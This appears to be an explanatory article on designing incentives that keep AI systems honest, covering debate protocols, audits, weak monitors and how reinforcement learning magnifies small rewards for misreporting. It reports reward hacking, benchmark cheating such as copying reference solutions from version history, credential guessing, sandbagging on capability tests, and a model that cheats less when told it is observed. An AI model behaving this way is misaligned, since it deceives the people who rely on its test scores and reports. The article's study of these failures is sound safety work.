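An estimator's error on a claim can be up to ρ times its error on the subclaims. With ρ = 4 and five rounds of breaking claims down, an estimator that is completely wrong about the original question may be wrong about the final claim by only 1/1,024. To compensate, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round. Suppose the estimator is wrong by x about a claim and by at most y about its subclaims. With a stake of s, it can expect to gain at most s(4y − x) in that round. The next round's stake is 4s, so it then loses 4sy for the error it carried over, which cancels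 the gain. If the last round is worth up to 1, an estimator that starts out completely wrong loses about 0.0007 overall against an honest prover.

An honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, where d is the number of times the debaters break a claim down. With ρ = 4 and d = 5, this minimum is about 0.00024. A prover that is always wrong earns almost nothing against a good estimator, so honesty has only a very small advantage.

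The main theorem uses an α-approximate Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator responds, and neither falls more than α short of the best it could do. The prover then answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5e of the questions correctly if α is less than e/ρ^(d+1) and if, on nearly all questions, it can give a stable breakdown whose subclaims it can answer. For the theorem to guarantee 95% accuracy with ρ = 4 and d = 5, α has to be below 0.0000024. If training stopped within 0.001 of the best strategies, the theorem would not rule out a prover that answers every question incorrectly.

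The theorem also requires a good estimator for every strategy the prover might choose. The proof shows that one exists, but constructs it using the correct answers, so in practice training has to find it. The upper limit on the estimator's size relative to the prover's includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion, and with 90 it is about 10^81. A far smaller estimator may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee one of practical size.

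Without stability, the estimator can still defeat false claims, but the prover may be unable to defend true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest using a proof checker for mathematics and debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence. The first version of their theorem was wrong because it defined stability incorrectly. They corrected the error in a later version.

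### An exact version, at the price of many debates

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims and states which of them are true. If the opponent shows that ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses immediately. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities calculated from the structure of the argument. At the end, a human checks the one remaining claim.

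Suppose the prover falsely says that 60 of the 90 studies support the drug. If no majority of the studies supports it, at least 15 of those 60 statements are false, so a statement picked at random is false at least a quarter of the time. Over five rounds, the chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1/1,024. An honest prover with a stable argument always wins, so lying can never improve its chances. This holds for each question individually, and the opponent doesn't need to know any of the answers.

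A lying prover may still win 1,023 debates out of 1,024. The overseer would have to run the debate about 3,000 times to catch it with 95% probability. That is a lot of work for one question, though far less than checking all 5.9 billion claims at the bottom of an argument in which each claim splits into 90 subclaims, five levels deep. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers.

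*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols in which a single model, with no opponent, proves its answer to a verifier. This would remove the risk of two debaters cooperating.

### Training debaters with an unreliable judge

The debate theorems assume that the final judgment is correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler form of debate in which the judge often made mistakes. They trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times. The solver's reward was the share of verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

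Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for long text. In early trials, its critiques became much longer and it won on almost every problem. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this, but left the critic less room to explain real mistakes. As in course allocation, the designers discovered a profitable misreport only after a search, in this case training, had found it.

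Kenton and colleagues describe a less favourable result from 2026. In an experiment by Wells and colleagues, debate improved accuracy, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model. Neither experiment used the rewards of prover-estimator debate, so neither tested its theorem.

### Advisers who influence their own grades

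A paid adviser's advice may still mislead the judge long after it is given. In *Beyond Self-Resolution*, Della Penna (2026) describes a company that wants to move its software to a new system and asks several AI providers for plans and forecasts. If the same language model chooses a provider and later decides whether the project succeeded, a persuasive proposal could win the contract and also lead the model to call a mediocre result a success.

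Della Penna's solution, settlement factorization, lets a report influence the decision but not the label that determines the adviser's own payment. The label must come from other evidence, such as hidden tests, later audits or other advisers' reports. Using separate prompts for the decision and the label is not enough. Della Penna cites evidence that language models acting as judges favour text they recognise as their own.

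The adviser's report usually still has some influence on the label. Della Penna calls this leakage ε, which here means the largest difference between the label's actual probabilities and those under a reference procedure that ignores the report. If the reference procedure would label a project a success 50% of the time, but a glowing proposal raises this to 60%, ε is at least 0.1. A designer without such a procedure can create one by running the same grader on a randomly drawn report instead of the adviser's own.

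If L is the difference between the highest and lowest possible payment, leakage reduces the advantage of honesty by at most 2Lε. Suppose an adviser earns 1 for predicting the label correctly and 0 otherwise, and the reference gives success and failure equal chances, so neither prediction should have an advantage. If predicting success raises the chance of that label to 60%, the adviser gains 0.1 by predicting it. If the grader instead favours success 60% of the time whatever the adviser writes, predicting success earns 0.6 and predicting failure earns 0.4. The difference is 0.2, which equals 2Lε with L = 1 and ε = 0.1. An adviser can therefore profit from a biased grader without influencing it.

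The adviser may also care about the decision itself, for example because it wants the contract. Let D be the most it could gain from changing the decision, and γ the advantage of honest advice under the reference label, before subtracting D. Honesty is certain to pay if

γ > D + 2Lε.

With γ = 0.3, L = 1 and D = 0.1, the adviser stays honest as long as leakage is below 0.1. Higher payments increase both γ and L, which makes D less important, but they don't change ε. The table shows how this leakage limit changes as payments rise. The last column gives the share of cases the designer would have to audit if ε were 0.2.

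| Payments multiplied by | Honesty survives if ε is below | Audits needed if ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | more than 50% |
| 10 | 0.145 | more than 27.5% |
| 100 | 0.1495 | more than 25.3% |
| No limit | 0.150 | more than 25% |

If ε is 0.2 and there are no audits, higher payments increase the incentive to lie. In the worst case, multiplying them by ten raises the gain from lying from 0.2 to 1.1.

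Another option is to pay all the advisers according to how their joint decision turns out, but each report then affects the decision less as the number of advisers grows. Suppose each adviser is right about a fact 70% of the time, the decision follows the majority, and payments range from 0 to 1. Honesty then raises an adviser's expected payment by at most 0.031 with 21 advisers and 0.000013 with 101. If each adviser is instead paid for agreeing with the majority of the others, the gain from honesty is about 0.37 with 21 advisers and approaches 0.4 as the number grows.

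### Random audits and what tests cannot show

In an audit, the designer pays the adviser according to the reference label instead of the usual one. If this happens with probability p, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. Honesty is certain to pay if p is greater than

1 − (γ − D)/(2Lε).

Auditing resembles Nissim and colleagues' method of occasionally using a rule that punishes lies, except that an audit only replaces the label. Auditing less often than the required rate provides no guarantee. In the first row of the table, a lie could still be profitable in the worst case if 40% of cases were audited.

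The adviser must not be able to predict or influence which cases the designer audits. If the designer were less likely to audit long reports, for instance, an adviser could lie only in long reports. Della Penna suggests committing in advance to a source of random numbers that no report can affect.

The designer has to know ε to work out how many audits are necessary. Testing the grader from the outside can find leakage, but it can show only that ε is at least some amount, because there are too many possible reports and labels to try them all. The search for profitable lies in course allocation has the same limit.

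Testing the parts of a label separately can also be misleading. Suppose two graders each say yes half of the time, whatever the adviser does, but they always agree if the adviser was honest and always disagree if it lied. A payment based on whether they agree then depends entirely on the report, even though each grader's answer looks independent of the report when tested alone.

An upper limit on ε therefore has to come from the way the grader works, and differential privacy can provide one. A privacy parameter of 0.1 would keep ε below about 0.095, just low enough for the example without audits. But the noise this requires also makes the label less informative, which reduces γ.

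Della Penna's guarantee covers one adviser acting alone. Excluding an adviser's own report does little good if the adviser's owner controls several others. The guarantee also does not ensure that the label is correct, or that a particular language model will find its best strategy.

### Rewards large enough to make honesty exact

Exact incentives for honesty may cost less with AI than in human markets, because rewarding a model can be free and because, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, a model can hide a capability but can't fake one.

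Their peer scoring scheme shows how free rewards could work. Each agent has a private type, either high or low. A high-type agent believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's type is also high, while a low-type agent is certain that the other's is high. The mechanism scores each report as a prediction of the other agent's report. An agent that misreports submits the wrong prediction, which lowers its average score by 2/9. The mechanism also cancels the agent's private benefit from the intended action and prohibits all other actions.

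If an agent could privately gain up to 1 by lying, multiplying the scores by 4.5 would be enough to deter it. Free rewards can outweigh an agent's interest in the decision, but they can't fix a score that the agent influences. The scheme does not contradict Della Penna's result, because an agent in it cannot influence the report that determines its score.

### When evaluations can detect hidden capability

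Bergemann and colleagues also ask when a developer can prevent sandbagging by linking a model's permissions to its test scores. In their example, the human wants the AI to choose an action that matches a number between 0 and 1, which only the AI can see. The AI's preferred action exceeds that number by its bias, b. Its capability, c, is the highest action it can take. After testing the model, the developer sets a cap on its actions, such as a spending limit. If the developer knew b and c, the ideal cap would be 1 − b, or c if that is lower.

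| Capability | Bias, if it falls with capability | Ideal cap | Bias, if it rises with capability | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If more capable models are less biased, models that score higher get looser caps. No model gains by hiding its ability, and the developer does as well as if it had known everything from the start.

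If more capable models are more biased, the ideal cap is tighter for the most capable model than for the one below it. The most capable model would therefore pretend to have a capability of 0.8. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the developer's best option is then to set the same cap for every model, so the tests don't help the developer set caps. If capabilities are evenly spread, the best common cap is about 0.75.

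The developer needs to know whether bias rises or falls with capability. If bias rises but the developer believes it falls, it will give the most capable model a cap of 0.9 instead of 0.7, which increases the average loss from that model by about 17%. The model will still report its capability honestly, because doing so gets it the loosest cap.

### A weak monitor for a strong model

In another example, a weak AI monitor can see a stronger model's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning, but has a bias of its own. Giving the monitor more control may help or hurt, depending on how likely the strong model is to be biased. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1 and the strong model's is either 0.3 or zero. If the monitor sets the strong model's rewards, it makes the model act on the monitor's preferences, and the average squared error is 0.01. If the monitor can only approve or reject the model, it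 always approves. The error is then 0.0045 if the model has a 5% chance of being biased, but 0.045 if the chance is 50%.

The human can do even better by limiting which rewards the monitor may choose. Bergemann and colleagues construct a menu with one set of rewards for each bias the monitor might report. Each set exactly cancels the reported bias. It also makes two extreme actions attractive to the strong model, but only if the monitor has misreported. Those actions are so bad for the monitor that it does best only by telling the truth, and the strong model does exactly what the human wants. The human needs to know only an upper limit on the monitor's bias. With a limit of 0.1, the extreme actions could be 1.6 and −0.6.

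This scheme assumes that the monitor never makes an honest mistake. If the monitor underestimates the strong model's bias by 0.05, the strong model will take an extreme action about 5% of the time. In a real system, the threat that keeps the monitor honest could be more dangerous than the bias the scheme is meant to correct.

### What the exact schemes require

All of these schemes depend on the designer keeping its promises. Where bias rises with capability, the common cap works only if the developer ignores the test scores. But a developer that discovered an especially capable model would want to tighten its cap, and a model that could predict this would have an incentive to underperform on the tests. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that designers may change a mechanism after seeing how agents behave, but their analysis does not cover this possibility.

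The designer also has to know a lot in advance. Peer scoring requires knowing what each type of agent believes about the others. If two types hold nearly the same beliefs, their predictions hardly differ, and the rewards needed to separate them become enormous. Another scheme links the rewards of two models with opposing biases so that both act almost exactly as the human wants, but it works only if the designer knows how one model's bias depends on the other's. Peer scoring, like peer prediction, also has equilibria in which agents do not report truthfully.

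The most doubtful assumption is that the agent values the designer's reward in the same units as its own preferences, which lets Bergemann and colleagues add the two together. During training, a reward is a number that the developer's algorithm uses to update the model. Doubling it does not necessarily double the weight that the finished model gives to any outcome. Some training algorithms also standardise rewards within each batch, so multiplying them all by the same amount has no effect.

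Prohibitions, such as the caps in the sandbagging example, depend less on this assumption because software can block an action regardless of the model's goals. But if a deployed model does not value reward itself, the developer can offer it only things it does value, perhaps access to tools or more autonomy, which are limited and have drawbacks.

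## What training does with a small reward for misreporting

A person may overlook or ignore a small gain from lying, but training can reinforce the lying even if the model does not know why it is rewarded. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines incentives for AI by this effect of training, so a model has an incentive towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely.

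### The odds of a misreport

In reinforcement learning, a model answers many prompts, and the algorithm raises the probability of answers that earn high rewards. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. They then try to maximise

E[R(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

R(y) is the reward for answer y, and π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give that answer. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's answers and is zero if the two models give every answer with the same probability. The weight β sets how much reward the developer would give up to keep the two models similar.

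At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so R(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every answer. Suppose a misreport m earns ε more than the truthful report t. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives

π(m)/π(t) = e^(ε/β) · π₀(m)/π₀(t).

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the misreport by e^(ε/β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the general derivation. The formula has long been used in statistical physics, and researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it, according to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026).

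The table shows the effect of a gain of 0.01 on a model that chooses between two reports and initially misreports once in 1,000 answers.

| β | Odds of misreporting multiplied by | Share of misreports at the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.105 | 0.11% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.002 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 96% |

The same ε is negligible in the first row and decisive in the last, so whether a gain is small depends on β. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. The ratio ε/β therefore stays meaningful when a designer rescales the rewards, unlike ε alone.

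*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point, that as β shrinks towards zero, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the original model. With no penalty, the optimal policy always misreports, however small ε is. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty counteracts but does not remove.

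Exact truthfulness keeps ε at or below zero, so training never favours a misreport. But if a misreport earns as much as the truth, as it did for most of the applicants who passed up scholarships, the factor is 1 and training leaves misreporting as common as before. A tiny advantage for honesty doesn't help much either. The honest prover's guaranteed advantage of 0.00024 in the earlier debate example would raise the odds of honesty by only 28% at β = 0.001.

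### Short runs, rare lies and noisy rewards

The formula describes the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models how the penalty acts over time. It pulls the log-odds of a bad answer back towards their original value, and pulls harder the further they have moved. If the reward adds a steady push of ε, the log-odds of a misreport rise by

(ε/β)(1 − e^(−βt))

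after training time t. With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, the odds have grown 2.6-fold after 100 units of time, about 560-fold after 1,000 and almost the full 22,000-fold after 10,000. At first the rise is close to εt whatever β is, so a short test run can make a weak penalty look safe.

According to *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy's shortfall from the best achievable value of the objective equals β times its KL divergence from the optimal policy. In the last row of the table, a model that still misreports only once in 1,000 answers falls short by about 0.003. A developer who stopped training that close to the optimum could have an almost entirely truthful model, even though further training could produce one that nearly always lies.

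Training also can't reinforce a misreport that the model never tries. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) notes that even as β approaches zero, optimisation covers only actions that have some probability under the reference model. If a model produces a particular misreport once in a million answers, a run of 100,000 answers has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. This protection is weaker if other training has already made similar misreports more likely. A deliberate search, like the one in course allocation, can also try reports that nobody would have submitted.

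Noise in the reward also slows learning. Suppose a truthful report earns a reward of 1 with probability 50% and 0 otherwise, while a misreport earns 1 with probability 51%. An observer would need about 20,000 reports of each kind before the difference reached two standard errors, which would take 20 million answers if the model misreports once per 1,000 answers. Training updates the model before that point, however, and ε always pushes it toward misreporting, whereas random errors push it in both directions. The effects can also add up if similar misreports earn more reward on many prompts.

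### When training magnifies the gain

Some training algorithms rescale ε before using it. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method, a model gives several answers to the same prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and, in the standard version, divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group has two answers that earn 0.50 and 0.51, their adjusted rewards are −1 and +1, the same as if they had earned 0 and 1. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, only the sign of the difference affects the adjusted rewards.

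Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, shows how much damage this can do. Wang trained small language models on tasks in simulated text environments. In one, ALFWorld, a model earned a reward of 10 for completing a task and nothing for failing. Wang added a small bonus for getting better at predicting what the model would observe next. The bonus could total at most 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01 per task, depending on the run.

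At all three settings, the model ended up completing at most 1% of the tasks. It had learned to stay in situations it could predict almost perfectly. The cause was the groups in which every attempt failed. Those attempts differed mainly in their bonus, and dividing by the standard deviation removed the effect of the bonus's size. When Wang removed only that division, models with the bonus did about as well as models without it.

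The magnification depends on what else varies within a group. If half of the answers earn 0 and half earn 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, so normalisation turns a gain of 0.01 into only 0.02. In Wang's runs, a large enough spread in the penalties for invalid actions could also have made the bonus negligible. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem in image generation, where a reward model gives nearly identical scores and normalisation leads the image model to optimise for meaningless differences. A designer therefore has to compare β with the gain after normalisation, since the original gain may be hundreds of times smaller.

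### Shortcuts that models have learned

AI researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns reward in a way the designer did not intend. A test score is a report about ability, so a model that passes by cheating misreports what it can do. Such cheating complicates Bergemann and colleagues' claim that a model cannot fake a skill, because their argument requires a test that no model can pass without the skill.

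Developers sometimes reward such behaviour by accident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes training environments in which the model used a computer and could earn reward by guessing login credentials. Related reward hacking then appeared in environments held out of training. Anthropic checked every computer-use environment and removed the faulty ones from future runs. The spread to other environments matters for any calculation of ε, because a flaw in one protocol can raise a model's starting odds of misreporting in another.

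In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) looked for cheating in 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed benchmark tests. Language models judged each run and counted it as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a shortcut that affected its grade. Two human reviewers agreed with each other on 31 of 39 sample runs, and the models reached the same verdict on all 31. The table gives the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks.

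| Developer | Older model | Model with the highest rate | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6-Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

Much of the cheating consisted of finding the reference solution in the project's version history. The conditions differed between models, so the table can't show how much of each change came from training. Differences in which tasks each model passed don't fully explain the fall in cheating at Anthropic, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the tasks that Fable 5.1 also passed.

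These rates are evidence that models use shortcuts, but not of how models respond to small gains, because copying a solution can turn a failure into a pass, which may be the largest gain available. Wang's experiment is closer to the case of a tiny ε, although he rewarded prediction instead of misreporting.

### Openings that models left alone

Models do not exploit every flaw. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the exploit rate ranged from 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The task matters at least as much as the model. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) found no hacking by any agent on a set of mathematics competition problems, but its automated judge flagged most runs on another benchmark. Luo and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o3 hacked 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, perhaps because it could see the scoring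 function only in the first set.

Instructions reduce cheating less reliably. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks, and seven models took them in 21% to 76% of runs. An instruction to produce valid results lowered the average rate by only 6 percentage points, and one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, cheated 8 percentage points more often. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, reports a larger effect for Claude Mythos Preview, whose hacking rate on impossible coding problems fell from 37.5% to 20% with an instruction against hacking. On impossible computer-use tasks, a similar instruction cut the rate for Mythos Preview from 13.3% to 3.8% but raised it for Opus 4.6 from 24% to 31.6%.

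An instruction lowers the odds of a misreport without changing the reward for it. Reducing the probability from 37.5% to 20% divides the odds by 2.4. If later training still rewarded hacks, a ratio ε/β of about 0.9 would be enough to undo that improvement.

Closing a loophole removes the gain from exploiting it. After Luo and colleagues patched several tasks, no agent they tested reached the hidden solutions. Their first patches sometimes blocked one route but left another open, so they had to run new agents on the repaired tasks as well as repeat the old exploits. They also report that DeepSeek found its agents looking for answers through unintended routes during training and responded by restricting access to files and networks.

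A low rate of misreporting in tests may not mean a low rate elsewhere. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a quick experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the findings very tentative, but they raise the possibility that a model has learned when cheating goes unpunished instead of learning not to cheat.

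### When the other participants are learning too

The e^(ε/β) formula treats the gain from a misreport as fixed. In peer prediction, that gain depends on what the other participants report, and training may be changing those participants at the same time. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) studies two participants who answer a long series of yes-or-no questions. In each round, a participant gains 1 if the two reports agree and loses 1 if her report matches the other's report from the previous round. The penalty removes any reward for always giving the same answer.

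At the answer rates in the earlier bug example, two honest participants each earn 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 per round on average, and so do two who reverse their answers. A participant who reverses her answers while the other is honest earns 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3.

Feng and colleagues first assume only that each participant has no regret, meaning that in the long run her average payoff is about as high as the best fixed strategy would have given her. They prove that under any mechanism whose payments depend on a fixed number of recent rounds, some no-regret learners never settle on truthful reporting. Two participants can follow a sequence of answers that ignores the questions, so their reports contain no information, even though the average gain from switching to a fixed strategy shrinks to zero.

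The paper obtains a better result for learners who choose strategies by their accumulated rewards and put nearly all their weight on a strategy that gets far enough ahead. Two such learners almost surely end up either both answering truthfully or both reversing their answers. An overseer who knows which answer should be more common may be able to tell these two outcomes apart. The original proof had a gap, which a later version fixed by adding a condition on how quickly learners abandon inferior strategies. The paper's simulations do not confirm the theorem, since the code drew answers from a distribution that violates the theorem's assumptions.

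One of these learning rules, multiplicative weights, chooses each strategy with probability proportional to e^(hG), where G is the strategy's accumulated reward and h is the learning rate. If a misreport earns ε more than the truth in every round, its odds relative to the truth grow by a factor of e^(hεT) after T rounds. With h = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, that factor is 2.7 after 1,000 rounds and about 22,000 after 10,000. Nothing pulls this learner back towards its starting point, so hT takes the place of 1/β. This kind of learner settles on truthful reporting when honesty is strictly better, but it will abandon truthful reporting in an approximately truthful mechanism if the same misreport keeps earning more. If the misreport that earns more changes unpredictably from round to round, the gains may never accumulate for any one strategy.

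This limits what approximate guarantees can show about training on peer prediction scores. Qiu and colleagues argue that rewarding models with their scores makes honest policies locally optimal. That follows if honesty is an exact equilibrium, but their theorem for models with different beliefs only keeps the gain from misreporting below ε. With ε = 0.1 and β = 0.01, training could still multiply the odds of a misreport by about 22,000.

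### Changing the rewards as the models change

Another way to deal with models that learn is to let the rewards change as they learn. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues study a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides whether to check the answers. Suppose a persuasive wrong answer gives the solver an extra 0.2 in reward, and getting caught subtracts 1. The solver then gains from wrong answers only if the auditor checks less than 20% of the time. The auditor gets 1 for catching a wrong answer, loses 0.5 for a false alarm and loses 0.1 for each check, so checking raises its expected reward only if fewer than 60% of the answers are right.

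The only equilibrium has the solver right 60% of the time and the auditor checking 20% of the time. If the solver becomes more reliable than that, the auditor has a reason to stop checking, and the solver again benefits from giving wrong answers. Doubling the penalty for the solver would halve the rate of checking but would not change how often the solver is right. The equilibrium is also unstable in general, so the models may never settle there.

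In the experiment, the solver was a model with 7 billion parameters that either wrote code for a programming problem or abstained. The auditor could write one test that it expected the code to fail. After each of 80 rounds of training, a controller measured the results on separate problems and chose one of eight sets of rewards for the next round. It favoured sets that had worked well recently but kept trying others.

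With these adaptive rewards, the share of answers that were wrong solutions fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. Three comparison methods with fixed rewards ended between 59.8% and 62.2%, so the adaptive method's share was 52% lower than the best of theirs. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the adaptive method's share was 56.8%, which was 32% lower than the 84% for a solver and auditor trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward.

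Part of the improvement came from abstaining more often. When the solver attempted a LiveCodeBench problem, it was right more often than the other models, but it solved fewer problems than the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward. It also scored below the untrained model on the researchers' measure of value, which gives some credit for abstaining. In a separate test without an auditor, a solver that earned a positive reward for abstaining learned to abstain almost every time.

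Agarwal, Lin and colleagues ran each method only once, so chance may account for some of the difference. Their controller also relied on tests that show whether code works. An overseer without such tests would need another way to judge the results, which the models could also learn to exploit.
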